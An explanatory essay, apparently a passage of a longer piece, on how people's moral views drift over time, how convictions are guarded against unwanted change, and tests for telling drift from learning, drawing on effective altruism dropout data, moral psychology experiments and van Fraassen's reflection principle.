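# Goal drift and moral conviction: how moral views shift and why people protect some of them

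## What goal drift and convictions are

People's moral views change over a lifetime. Some changes come from insight, as when a person hears a good argument or learns how others live, and revises what she thinks. Others come from influences she would have rejected if she had seen them coming, such as new friends whose approval she wants or a job that rewards a different outlook. Unwelcome changes of this sort are called goal drift. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor (2022) calls an opinion a conviction when its holder protects it against goal drift.

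Hannah is a hypothetical 25-year-old who gives a tenth of her income to charities working in countries she has never visited, because she believes that a distant stranger counts as much as a neighbour. She wonders whether she will still believe this at 45. By then, a mortgage, children, a move to another city or the arguments of persuasive people may have changed her mind. Many real people make a similar commitment. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate where their money does the most good, asks them to pledge at least 10% of their income for life, and its *August News* (2025) put the number who had signed at 10,000.

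### Opinions, goals and drift

Hannah's belief about strangers is a moral opinion, meaning a view about what is right, good or worth pursuing, whether she is nearly certain of it or holds it as her best guess. It differs from the factual beliefs that guide her giving. If she reads that one charity saves more lives per pound than another and moves her money to it, she has changed her mind about the charities but still wants the same things for the people they help.

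Many writers call changes in what people want at that level "value drift", though they do not all mean the same thing by it. The Effective Altruism Forum is a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out, from evidence and argument, how to do the most good. Its topic page on *value drift* defines the term neutrally as a change in the values that an individual or a community holds. Drift in that sense can be good, since people may grow wiser. But in another example on the page, someone talks to her future self and learns that she has moved to the opposite end of the political spectrum. Some people would be dismayed by the news and want to prevent the change.

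Goal drift here means only a change in someone's values that she would not endorse from her present standpoint. Suppose that Hannah, at 45, has come to think her own town has the first claim on her money. She may have met serious arguments that people owe more to those with whom they share a community, tested them against her old view for some years, and found the old view less convincing. At 25, Hannah could accept that as a fair way to change her mind. Or she may have joined a firm where everyone thought giving abroad was naive, stopped mentioning it, and noticed after a while that she agreed with them. At 25, she would object to that change, so it is goal drift, even though she ends up with the same opinion in both cases.

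The definition uses Hannah's earlier standpoint because she will probably approve of her later views however she came by them. It is fair to ask why a 25-year-old should get to judge, and any test for telling drift from learning has to address that question.

Hannah's opinion about strangers does not yet determine what she does with her life, but a life goal would. A life goal is an objective that someone pursues for its own sake throughout her life and cares about not losing. If Hannah gives because giving makes her feel useful, then giving is a means, and she could swap it for anything else that had the same effect. If she wants strangers to be better off, organises her life around that, and would be dismayed to learn that she will one day stop wanting it, she has a life goal. Gloor similarly distinguishes morality as an academic interest from morality as a life goal. A philosophy student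 might share Hannah's opinion and defend it well in seminars without organising any of her life around it. Gloor finds nothing wrong with having no life goals, but anyone who has one already has a reason to worry about drift, because caring about losing the goal is part of having it.

### Belief, motivation and conduct

Suppose Hannah has stopped giving by age 45. Someone who saw only her bank statements could not tell what had happened, because three things might have changed: what she believes is right, how much she cares about it, and what she does.

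Her beliefs, her concern for strangers and her giving can easily change independently of one another. She might decide that neighbours come first but, out of habit, leave her standing order to a foreign charity running for years. She might still say sincerely that strangers count as much as neighbours, but no longer be moved by the thought. Or she might believe and care exactly as she did at 25 but stop giving because she lost her job. She might even stop because she took a large pay cut to work for a charity, in which case she could be doing more for strangers than before.

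Darius Meissner drew part of this distinction in 2019, in a comment on the forum thread *Is value drift net-positive, net-negative, or neither?*. He defines value drift as an internal change in a person's value system or motivation, and lifestyle drift as an external change in her circumstances that makes her values harder to act on. He reserves both terms for changes that would remove most of the altruistic value one could expect from a person's life, so he measures drift by how much good is lost rather than by whether the person would endorse the change. If office gossip gradually moved Hannah from one good cause to another that did as much good, Meissner's definition would not cover the change, though at 25 she might still object to it.

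His version also treats belief and motivation together. Separating them is practical because they seem to call for different remedies. A good argument might convince a woman who has stopped believing that strangers matter, but it would do little for one who agrees with every step and no longer feels anything about it. Both changes can be goal drift, since valuing something normally involves being moved by it as well as judging it good. A change in conduct alone is not goal drift, though it may be a sign of it or a step towards it.

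Conduct is also the easiest of the three for outsiders to count, which makes the figures easy to misread. Whitfield (2025), in *GWWC's 2023–2024 impact evaluation (executive summary)*, reports that about 30% of people who took the 10% Pledge are recording donations on Giving What We Can's platform five years later. The other 70% have not necessarily drifted, because the pledge does not require anyone to record donations and many people never start recording them. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the evaluation, cites its estimate that 59.4% of pledgers record a donation in their first year, so the share falls from about 60% to about 30% over the following years.

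Some of that drop is probably a real drop in giving. Giving What We Can surveyed pledgers who do not record donations, and Whitfield says the surveys gave no meaningful sign that most of them are donating. The evaluation also found that average donations fall over time mainly because people drop out, while those who carry on give about as much as before. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, the next in the series, found that people leave faster than the organisation had estimated and that those who stay give more over time. All of this is evidence about conduct, and the donation records look the same whether a pledger who has stopped now thinks strangers matter less, holds the same views but no longer cares, or is out of work.

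### Where the idea of a conviction comes from

Gloor's definition of a conviction comes from the last post in a nine-part series on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether there are objective moral truths. On the series' opening page, *Moral Anti-Realism*, he describes moral realism as the view that there are objective moral values, so that a moral claim is either true or false. Moral anti-realism is the view that there are no objective moral values or normative facts. Gloor (2020), in *Sequence on moral anti-realism*, separates two questions that are often confused. The first is what people mean when they call something wrong, and the second is whether there is a moral reality that is the same whoever is speaking. The second is the one that matters for Hannah. If she says at 25 that strangers count as much as neighbours, and at 45 that they do not, a realist will hold that at most one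 of her two views is right, and that her outlook at either age has no bearing on which. An anti-realist denies that any fact independent of her outlook settles the question.

Thoughtful people are often unsure what is right. Gloor argues for anti-realism, which makes it unclear what they are unsure of, and he takes up this problem in his last post. The usual term, "moral uncertainty", suggests that they are unsure about the moral facts, but there may be no such facts.

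*Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension* (Gloor, 2022), the sixth post of the series, claims that moral uncertainty and confident moral realism do not go together. The last post suggests that someone with good grounds for confident realism would see the moral options clearly and find a single answer among them, so they would no longer be uncertain. If so, anyone who is still unsure, including Hannah, has to take anti-realism seriously. A realist can reply that people are often sure a question has an answer well before they find it, as with a long sum that nobody has worked out yet. The strength of this reply depends on what would justify confidence that ethics is like arithmetic in this respect, and Gloor thinks ethics probably isn't.

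Gloor's own answer to the question is that a person can be right or wrong about her idealized values, which are what she would value if she were "perfectly wise and informed". Hannah at 25 is neither. She has never met anyone her donations reach, has read only a handful of books on ethics, and has never had to choose between a stranger's child and her own. If a Hannah who had done all of this and thought it through without error would put neighbours first, then the present Hannah is making a mistake by her own standards, even if there are no moral facts. She can find out, as far as that is possible, through moral reflection, which means examining and revising her views in light of argument, evidence and experience. Reading a critic of foreign aid would be part of this, as would spending a month with the people the aid is for. Because idealized values give her something to aim at, an anti-realist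 can sincerely call a change of mind an insight. Gloor doubts, however, that there is exactly one set of values at which a wiser Hannah would arrive.

He therefore proposes dividing moral uncertainty into three kinds. A person may be leaving the question to reflection, assuming that her better-informed self would know the answer. Her values may be indeterminate, so that even complete knowledge of her beliefs and psychology would not settle them. Or she may be unsure whether moral realism is true, and perhaps act as though it were because she thinks her actions matter less if it is false.

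Gloor describes how people would go about reflecting if they had unlimited time and help. Some would try to learn as much as possible before favouring any view. Others would start with opinions that they guard, and he says in passing that guarding an opinion turns it into a conviction. The term therefore describes how someone treats an opinion, regardless of whether the opinion is true or how extreme it is. If Hannah and a friend held exactly the same opinion about strangers but only one of them took care not to lose it, only that person would have a conviction.

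In the comments under the post, a reader told Gloor that he could not see how to protect a moral view from a persuasive argument he might hear later, short of hard-coding the view into his mind or refusing to listen, and he thought it dangerous to do either to one's own beliefs. Gloor replied that he had nothing so strong in mind. A conviction, he wrote, is little more than whatever makes someone very confident that she will not change her mind, along with a sense of importance, because convictions bear on a person's life goals. He compared this with beetroot, which he does not expect ever to like. If he joined a community that thought beetroot was cool, and peer pressure led him to like it, he would not consider this much of a tragedy. He would mind much more if his moral convictions changed in the same way. He would still be open to changing them by a process he endorses, and he expects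 that to happen now and then. If it happened often, he would conclude that he had been too confident.

The answer in the comments does not quite match the definition in the post. Confidence that one will not change one's mind is a prediction, while safeguarding an opinion is an action, and a person can have either without the other. Hannah may be so sure of her view about strangers that it never occurs to her to protect it, or she may protect it because she is not sure it would survive ten years in the wrong company. Gloor allows for the second case. One of his good reasons for forming convictions early is that a person distrusts her ability to resist unwanted changes of opinion and finds her present views too important to risk. The post's definition is therefore more useful, though the comments add a limit to it. A conviction is an opinion that someone safeguards against goal drift while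 leaving room for changes she would endorse.

By that standard Hannah has no conviction yet. She has a moral opinion, perhaps a life goal, and a worry about the next twenty years. If she protects every view she holds at 25, she will still hold any mistaken ones at 45, but if she protects none of them, her values will depend on whatever influences her next.

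## How moral views shift, and how much they do

Hannah's views could shift because of the people she works with, the way she explains her own conduct to herself, or the order in which she hears arguments. Psychologists' experiments on influences like these mostly show that moral judgments are easy to move. Surveys that question the same people over several years show much less movement. The two findings are compatible, since a judgment can shift and then return to where it was within a few days.

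### Company

Suppose Hannah takes the job at the firm where everyone thinks giving abroad is naive. Nobody argues with her, but her colleagues make a few jokes and she learns to avoid the subject. She wants to get on with them, and she may reasonably wonder whether so many sensible people know something she doesn't. What she says changes first, and because nobody has openly argued with her, she may well not notice that she has stopped talking about giving abroad.

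People who have made commitments like hers seem to know that the people around them affect whether they keep those commitments. Marisa Jurczyk interviewed 18 members of the effective altruism movement for her undergraduate thesis and reports the results in *A Qualitative Analysis of Value Drift in EA* (2020). Fifteen said they would stop being effective altruists if they lost their connection with the movement, for example by losing a job at one of its organisations, moving to a town with no local group, or falling out with other members.

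Jurczyk turns to *Connected*, a book on social networks by Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler, for evidence about what actually happens to people rather than what they expect to happen. By Jurczyk's account, a Democrat becomes more likely to turn Republican when a Republican joins their circle of friends, or even the circle of a friend's friend. Findings like this are hard to interpret because friends also resemble one another for other reasons. People choose friends who already agree with them, and friends often live in the same town and follow the same news. An experimenter could separate these explanations by assigning people their friends at random, but this is seldom possible.

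It is also unclear whether Hannah's colleagues change what she thinks or only what she says at lunch.

### Reasons found afterwards

She could get from silence to agreement by noticing that she no longer gives abroad or talks about it, wondering why, and coming up with a reason. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) showed how readily people give reasons for moral opinions they never held.

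Researchers asked 160 people walking through a park to fill in a survey on a clipboard. About half rated general moral principles, and the rest rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should be free to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. The scale ran from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). The participants then turned back to the first page, read three of their answers aloud and explained them. By this time, glue on the back of the clipboard had pulled a slip of paper off the page, revealing statements with the opposite meaning. The participants' ratings were unchanged, so someone who had strongly agreed that governments should not monitor email now appeared to have strongly agreed that they should.

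The experimenters reversed two of the three answers in this way. Participants missed slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Those who noticed a reversal usually assumed they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Three raters who did not know the original answers then read transcripts of the participants' responses. They agreed that 53% of the participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once.

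People noticed the reversals more often when they held a view strongly, marking a number near either end of the scale, but even at the very ends they missed nearly a third. Participants who described their moral opinions in general as strong did no better than the rest. Politically active participants noticed more of the reversals on current issues. If Hannah's case is similar, thinking of herself as principled will not help her much, but working regularly on the problems she cares about might.

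The experiment took minutes, and Hall and colleagues explained the trick at the end. They suspect that some of the reversed opinions would have lasted without the explanation, but they did not test this. They also suggest that on questions as complicated as some of those in the survey, a person who can see the case for both sides may be thinking better than one who never changes their mind.

None of these people had anything to gain from their new opinions, but Hannah would have. If she had stopped giving when her mortgage payments went up, believing that neighbours come first would spare her some guilt. She could probably make a decent argument for that view, and she might sincerely believe the argument was why she had stopped.

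Twelve of Jurczyk's interviewees named a competing value, such as family, comfort or other people's good opinion, as a reason why they or others might withdraw from the movement. Jurczyk classes these cases as reordering the values one already has, as distinct from gaining or losing a value. She gives the example of a woman who wants to live frugally so that she can give more, until her best friends invite her on an expensive trip. Reordering can be honest. A mother who starts to put her child ahead of strangers may have learned what it is like to have a child. The reordering is self-serving if she accepts a reason because it frees her from an obligation, and she would have trouble telling which of the two had happened.

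### Order and wording

Professional philosophers are a good group for testing whether careful thought steadies people's moral judgments, since they are trained in argument and many of them already know the cases that psychologists use. The best known of these cases is the trolley problem. In one version, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone flips a switch to divert it to a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the boxcar's path.

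Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave pairs of cases like this to philosophers and two comparison groups, varying which case came first. The order affected the philosophers about as much as it affected the other groups. Schwitzgebel gave some of the figures in a blog post, *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (2011). When the pushing case came first, 73% of the philosophers rated the two acts as morally equivalent, compared with 54% when the switch case came first. The gap was wider among philosophers with doctorates who worked on ethics, at 75% against 50%, though the group was small enough that the difference could be due to chance. Most of the shift was in judgments of the switch case. People who have just condemned pushing a man to his death seem to find it awkward to approve of flipping a switch with the same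 result.

Later in the questionnaire, the philosophers said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means of saving others is worse than harming him as a side effect of saving them. The doctrine gives a reason to treat the two cases differently. Of the philosophers who saw the switch case first, 62% accepted it, compared with 46% of those who saw the push case first. Some had apparently adjusted a general principle to fit judgments that the order of the questions had helped to produce.

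Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran a larger study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), partly to test whether philosophers who had already formed a view, and could simply recall it, would avoid the order effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields, and asked the philosophers whether they knew the cases, regarded themselves as experts on them, and had held a stable opinion beforehand. The order effect was no smaller among those who said yes. Professors who specialised in ethics called the acts equivalent 26% of the time when the switch case came first and 56% of the time when it came second. This subgroup had only 99 people, so Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not conclude that specialists are more affected by order than other philosophers.

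They also told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to other versions of the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases swayed them just as much.

Wording had an even larger effect. In one problem, an unusual disease threatens 800 people. One programme will certainly save 200, and another has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. When the experimenters described problems of this kind in terms of lives saved, 32% of the philosophers chose the gamble. When they described the same outcomes in terms of deaths, 79% did. These answers would be defensible if participants took "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, since the safe programme might then save more. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt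 this explanation because the pattern weakened when the same wording appeared in a participant's second problem. Experts on the effect, who presumably knew that the numbers were meant to be exact, also showed it as strongly as anyone.

The finding about general principles held up less well. In the larger study, philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect at nearly the same rate whichever case they saw first (59% against 62%). However, the details of a case did affect their views on another principle. Some participants read about a man pushed by hand, and others about a man dropped through a trapdoor. Philosophers who read the trapdoor version were more likely to say that harming one person to help several is better when done face to face (32% against 22%). This mixed result matters more for Hannah than the firmer one about trolleys, because her view about strangers is closer to a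 principle than to a verdict on a single case. A guest post at the philosophy news site Daily Nous, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, says that later studies have confirmed the order effects among philosophers.

A philosopher who reads two stories about boxcars may give different answers on different occasions, depending on the order of the stories, and take each answer for her considered view. Nobody supposes that the stories change her ethics for good, but order might matter for longer outside the laboratory. Hannah will read some critic of foreign aid before or after she first meets someone whom aid has helped, and nobody can check what she would have believed if the order had been reversed.

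### Small steps and moving boundaries

Some changes are hard to notice because no single step is large. Jurczyk describes an employee who commits fraud once to cover up a bad quarter, finds it easier the next time, and ends up doing it routinely. Each fraud seems a small step from the last, but before the first one he would have been appalled by where it led.

*The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (2016), by Neil Garrett and colleagues, tested a mild form of this in the laboratory. Participants advised a partner on how much money was in a jar of coins, and under some rules they earned more if the partner guessed too high. When participants stood to profit, their exaggerations grew over the session. Brain scans of some participants showed a declining response in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and larger declines were followed by larger increases in dishonesty on the next decision.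 The results support the idea that a wrong feels less bad with repetition, but they do not show whether people also come to judge it less wrong, because the experiment measured how much people lied and not what they thought about lying. A session with small sums at stake is also very different from a career in fraud.

A person's standards can also move while her stated principles stay the same. For *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari and colleagues asked people to pick out items of a certain kind from a long series. In the simplest version, participants judged whether dots were blue or purple. As blue dots became rarer, participants began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the experimenters had warned them about the effect and paid them to resist it. In the moral version, participants could reject proposals for scientific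 studies as unethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants started to reject ambiguous ones that they would previously have accepted.

These participants would presumably have defined "unethical" the same way at the end as at the start, but they were applying the word to more things without noticing. Similarly, a nurse in a hospital that has almost eliminated the mistreatment of patients could come to find a brusque tone as objectionable as she once found a slap. That could mean she has become more sensitive to a real wrong that worse ones used to hide, or that she has lost her sense of proportion. The experiment can't show which, because the researchers chose the mix of proposals and there was no fact about where the line should fall.

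### The wish for a single principle

The influences described so far mostly change people's values without their trying, but people also change their values on purpose, by trying to make them fit together. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023), an essay mainly about how AI systems might acquire goals, begins with human examples of this. Ngo defines value systematization as learning to treat one's earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Hannah may have begun by caring about her sister, her friends and a boy she once saw begging. If she decides that in each case she cares because someone might suffer, and that suffering matters wherever it happens, her old concerns become instances of a single principle that also covers people she has never seen.

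Ngo compares this to a general scientific theory absorbing several narrower ones. Just as a scientist weighs a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data, someone systematizing her values weighs simplicity against keeping the values she already has, which Ngo calls conservatism. His clearest example is utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most welfare overall. He says utilitarians start from much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up with a rule that gives clear answers where those intuitions are vague or conflict. But they have to accept some conclusions that most people find repellent, so the view mainly attracts those who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. Extending one's concern from friends and family to a much larger group is a less drastic change, since most of the original values survive.

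People are strongly drawn to a single principle because separate rules can leave them stuck. Suppose Hannah believes both that she must keep her promises and that she must help people in serious need. She doesn't have to rank these duties until they clash. Then she can make an exception for that case, rely on intuition, or look for a deeper principle that explains both. If she finds one, it will settle later cases too, and it may imply that some promises never mattered in the way she thought.

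A more deflating explanation is that people forget why they adopted a general aim. Hannah might start supporting economic growth in poor countries as a practical way to help particular people she cares about. After ten years of reading and talking about growth, she might care about growth itself and hardly think of the people. On this account she has mistaken a convenient means for an end, rather than discovered that she valued growth all along. Ngo also describes values that narrow over time, as when someone who wants to do good in general gradually comes to care mainly about one cause.

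Perhaps not everyone feels this pull. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people stories about taboo acts that harmed nobody, including one about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before eating it, and asked whether the acts were wrong. Students at the University of Pennsylvania readily gave reasons for their answers, and 73% of them tolerated the act with the chicken because nobody was hurt. Working-class adults who heard the same stories outside a McDonald's a few blocks away were often puzzled when Haidt asked for a reason. The habit of bringing every moral judgment under one principle may depend a good deal on education.

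Of these ways of changing, systematizing is the one people are most likely to notice, because they can often say which principle they adopted and which opinions they gave up for it. It is also the hardest to classify as drift, because people who change this way generally believe they have come to understand their own values better.

### Lasting change and passing fluctuation

All this might suggest that people's moral views never stay the same for long. Testing this requires following the same people over time, and even then the results need careful interpretation.

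Suppose Hannah rates, from 1 to 7, how strongly she agrees that a distant stranger counts as much as a neighbour. She does this in three surveys, two years apart, and her first two answers are 6 and 4. If she has changed her mind, the 6 is out of date and the best guess for her third answer is 4. But she may have a settled view of about 5, and her answers may vary around it because of her mood, the week's news or a hasty reading of the question. In that case, both answers are equally good evidence of her view, and the best guess is about 5.

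Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey built a test on this idea in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, published in 2020. Their equation predicts people's third answers from the first two:

third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant, and β is how strongly the two earlier answers together predict the third. The important quantity is φ, the share of the weight given to the more recent answer. If φ is 1, the first answer adds nothing to the prediction once the second is known, as we would expect if people changed their minds and kept their new views. If φ is 1/2, the two answers are equally useful, as we would expect if people had settled views and their answers fluctuated around them. A value in between suggests a mixture.

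Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that interviewed several groups of people three times each between 2006 and 2014. The results were mixed but on the whole fitted settled views better than steady updating. Most of the recorded change seems to have been temporary or due to measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on questions about prominent public issues and publicly visible behaviour.

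The test has limits that matter for someone in Hannah's position. It covers four years of each person's life, and she is worried about twenty. Most of the 183 questions were not about morality, and attitudes that people tie to their sense of right and wrong tend to be steadier than others. A question can also look settled on average even if a few respondents changed their minds permanently. Measurement error can make views look more settled too, because if the second answer is partly noise, the first will help predict the third even among people who have changed. And φ cannot show whether someone changed because she learned something or because her friends wore her down.

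Moral judgments contain some of this noise. In *How Stable Are Moral Judgments?*, Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked people to rate the same acts in trolley-style dilemmas three times, about a week apart. Many people rated an act differently when they saw it again, though few of them can have acquired a new moral outlook in a week. A survey repeated years apart will show at least this much movement even if nobody's values have changed, so showing lasting change requires finding a larger shift.

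Reversed questionnaires and reordered trolley cases show how far a judgment can shift during an experiment, though people's views probably settle back afterwards. But if Hannah's colleagues nudge her every working day for ten years, her view has no chance to settle back, and her old answer eventually becomes a poor predictor of her next one.

### People who leave effective altruism

General surveys contain little information about people who have organised part of their lives around a demanding moral view. Effective altruists have tried to fill this gap by counting how many members drop out of their movement. In *Empirical data on value drift* (2018), Joey Savoie looked back at people he had met in his first year in the movement, about five years earlier. He included only those who had called themselves effective altruists for at least six months, had acted on it, and had stayed in close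 enough touch for him to know what they went on to do. He sorted them by how much the movement mattered in their lives, using donations of 50% and 10% of income as rough labels. He did not count a switch from one good cause to another as drift.

After five years, nine of the 16 people in the more committed group and eight of the 22 in the less committed group were still at their original level. Savoie found no single cause, though many of those who changed had moved from university to work, changed cities, married or had children. Most of the people he spoke to had been very confident that they would stay altruistic.

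Other groups have lost fewer people:

| Group | People | Period | How many left or cut back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savoie's more committed contacts | 16 | 5 years | 7 fell below that level, of whom about 2 left altogether |
| Savoie's less committed contacts | 22 | 5 years | 14 fell below that level |
| Early team of the Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 | 17 | 6.5 years | about a quarter |
| Everyone at a weekend retreat in 2014 | 69 | 6 years | about 10 left |
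| Speakers at the same retreat | 24 | 6 years | 1 left |
| People who answered the movement's 2014 survey | about 1,500 | 4 years | about 40% left |

Each of these figures needs some care. The last one compares two totals. About 1,500 people took the survey in 2014, and 885 people who took it in 2018 said they had joined by 2014, so the missing 40% includes anyone who was too busy to fill in the form. One member of the early team pointed out under Savoie's post that they were all students and volunteers in 2011, although the team looks like a group of founders. Two years after that first count, one of them had stopped identifying with the movement and another had returned to work for it.

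An analysis that pooled samples like these estimated an average five-year dropout rate of about 23%, with a 90% interval from 5% to 41%. The interval is more useful than the average because it mostly reflects real differences between groups. The dropout rate was about 21 percentage points lower among the most involved people, or 31 points lower when the model was set up differently. Heavy involvement may keep people in, but the people whom the movement suits best would probably become heavily involved and stay anyway. The samples are too small to separate these explanations.

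Like donation records, these counts do not measure values directly. Someone can leave the movement and keep all her beliefs. Effective altruists who hope their ideas will spread beyond their own circle should expect some people to hold those ideas without belonging to it. Someone who still attends meetings and fills in surveys may also have stopped caring years ago, and she will not appear in a count of dropouts.

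One commenter on Savoie's post had seen the confusion do harm. After she had a baby, people in the movement, including some who had known her for years, assumed that she no longer wanted to do important work and might prefer to stay at home. Nobody asked the baby's father, who was also an effective altruist. She pointed out that members often hear about opportunities informally, so when people assume a parent has lost interest, that parent may stop hearing about them and contribute less for that reason alone. Savoie agreed that it would be better to separate changes in what people value from changes in what they do. He had used one term for both partly because he expected the first to lead to the second. The commenter thought people usually change what they do first and their values follow. The clipboard experiment makes her view plausible, but nobody has followed a group of altruists closely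 enough to see which happens more often.

Interviews can get closer to what people value than a count can, but people who have left a movement can be hard to reach. Only three of Jurczyk's 18 interviewees thought they had drifted from the movement's values, and none of the three had left. One blamed a conflict with other members, another burnout, and the third both burnout and a move away from a city with an active group. Jurczyk points out that her sample leans heavily towards people who stayed. She asked her interviewees to put her in touch with others who had withdrawn or left, but only two of those people agreed to talk, and both were still substantially involved. People who have lost interest in a movement are unlikely to spend an hour discussing it, especially if they expect its members to disapprove of them.

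People also judge whether someone has drifted partly by whether they like the result. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (2025) repeated an earlier experiment with about 800 participants, who read about people who had changed and judged whether each change had brought out the person's true self. They were more inclined to say it had when the change was morally good (an average score of 2.72) than when it was bad (2.14) or neutral (1.46). If Hannah stops giving abroad and devotes herself to her town, her neighbours may think she has found her true self, while her old friends in the movement may say she has drifted.

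People also seem to be bad at predicting their own drift. Half of Jurczyk's interviewees thought themselves unlikely to experience it, and only two put their chances near the base rate she uses, 40 to 50% over five years. As a group, they expected drift to affect the general population most, effective altruists less, and themselves least. Some of them may well be right, since they were unusually involved, but the people Savoie saw drift away had been just as sure that they wouldn't.

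## How to tell drift from learning

Hannah's neighbours and her old friends disagree about whether she has drifted, and both groups seem to judge by how much they like her new views. She would do better with a test she could apply before anyone had settled which of her views is right. She could ask whether her later self approves of the change, whether her present self would approve of it, whether the influence on her worked only because of its content, or whether it moved her towards the truth. All four questions are sensible, but each gives the wrong answer or no answer in at least one case.

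### Approval afterwards

The simplest test is to wait. If Hannah at 45 is glad that she changed her mind, then perhaps she learned something.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whose essay on idealized values Gloor quotes in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, describes a case that suggests this is too simple. He imagines a novel that contains no false statements or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists, who believe the book has shown them a better way to live. Suppose an altruist learns, before she opens it, that it would do the same to her. She knows she would approve of the change afterwards, but this doesn't reassure her, because her approval would be one of the book's effects. Similarly, anyone able to brainwash Hannah into wanting nothing except paper clips could probably make her grateful for it too.

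A person can also learn something and never come to approve of how it changed their views. A man who discovers that his family's money came from a fraud may come to think he owes the money to the victims, and wish for the rest of his life that he had never looked into where it came from.

### Approval beforehand

The definition of goal drift relies on the earlier standpoint, which works better for the novel because the altruist can object to the change before the book has influenced her. But if Hannah at 25 judged only the conclusions, she would reject nearly every change of mind, since she disagrees with the views she doesn't hold, so she has to judge how she would come to change.

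People can also be wrong about which changes to their values they should approve. Consider a young man who grew up in a strict sect and approves only of changes that his elders recommend. If he reads some history and stops believing that outsiders are wicked, his earlier self would condemn the way it happened, yet it seems wrong to call this drift. Other people are too trusting. Carlsmith mentions someone who would happily agree to look at a pattern of whirling pixels that was going to scramble his values.

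Even a careful, open-minded person can find it hard to tell drift from learning. In another of Carlsmith's cases, a machine produces bliss, and its regular users come to believe that time in it is the highest good because it gives their brains very strong reward signals. These signals are the same in kind as those from travel, good food or falling in love. A woman who now values several things above pleasure learns that she would come to agree with them if she used it regularly. She may call this addiction, but she has never tried the machine, so she may not be the best judge of its value, just as people who have never been in love are not the best judges of how much it matters.

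Gloor describes a similar danger, which he calls an addiction trap. Someone tries out simulated pleasures to learn about them, and centuries later he is still there and has forgotten many of his ideals. This case is easier to classify because he forgot those ideals without weighing them against anything. Carlsmith's users may remember what they used to care about and think it was worth less.

### Content

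Carlsmith also considers a test based on how the influence worked, not on approval. It counts against an influence if it would have worked with any message. A speaker who could talk an audience into anything has given them no particular reason to believe what he said. The influence in the clipboard experiment also worked regardless of the message, since participants defended whichever opinion the slip of paper attributed to them.

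Hannah could apply this test by imagining that her colleagues had all admired people who give abroad and joked about people who don't. If she thinks she would have drifted just as easily toward that view, then her colleagues changed her mind, and the case against foreign aid had little to do with it.

However, many attachments that people value would fail this test. Most people who love their home town or family would have loved a different one if they had grown up in it, yet few regard these attachments as a kind of corruption. People usually object to an influence that works regardless of content because it is a poor guide to the truth, but someone who loves Leeds rather than Lyon isn't claiming to know a truth that people in Lyon have missed.

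There are also bad influences whose effect depends entirely on their content. The egoist novel is one, because nobody could expect the same book to work with an altruistic message. Gloor worries about arguments that persuade people by exploiting quirks of the human mind. He imagines a sweet so delicious that many people would give up all their other values to eat more of it. They might feel they had been convinced of a morality centred on sweets, while an observer would suspect that something had gone wrong. A less delicious sweet would not have had this effect, so the change passes the test. One could require the influence to work through *relevant* content, but anyone who could identify that content would hardly need the test.

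### Truth

If the problem with the speaker is that his audience would have believed him whether or not he was right, it seems better to ask about truth directly. A change would then count as learning if it was likely to happen when the new view is right and unlikely when it is wrong. For example, if someone comes to believe that two plus two is five, we can tell she is mistaken without asking how she feels about the change.

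This test covers only beliefs. If Hannah keeps her belief about strangers but stops caring about them, she has drifted without acquiring a false belief that the test could detect.

She also can't compare her later belief with the truth directly, because she would need to know the truth already. Instead, she can estimate how likely an influence is to lead her toward it. Philosophers who study degrees of belief have worked out fairly precisely what this estimate involves, starting from the question of how much a person should trust her own later opinions.

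### The reflection principle

Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends a rule that he first proposed in 1984 and calls the reflection principle. It treats a person's later self as an expert:

P_now(H given P_later(H) = r) = r

Here H is any claim, P_now is how probable she thinks it is today, and P_later is how probable she will think it is later. Supposing she will later be 70% confident of H, she should be 70% confident of it now. If she doesn't know how confident she will be, she should average the confidence levels she might end up with, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone equally likely to end up 60% or 20% confident should be 40% confident today.

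The rule is easiest to accept for someone with a good method for revising opinions. Van Fraassen describes a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news and updates the forecast overnight. A colleague reads the forecaster's manual and finds that the morning forecast will put the chance below 20% whatever data come in. The evening forecast is defective, and the forecaster should lower it now.

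The original defence of the rule used bets. A person who breaks it will regard a series of bets, some placed now and some later, as fair, even though together they lose her money whatever happens. Van Fraassen no longer relies on this kind of argument, but he still uses it for illustration. One of his examples is about values rather than beliefs. A boy called Pierino thinks a block is worth three marbles, and he knows that in a year he will think a marble is worth three blocks. He sells three marbles for one block today. A year later he buys the three marbles back for nine blocks. Both trades seem fair to him when he makes them, but he ends up eight blocks poorer. To avoid this, he must value blocks today within the range of values he thinks he may put on them later.

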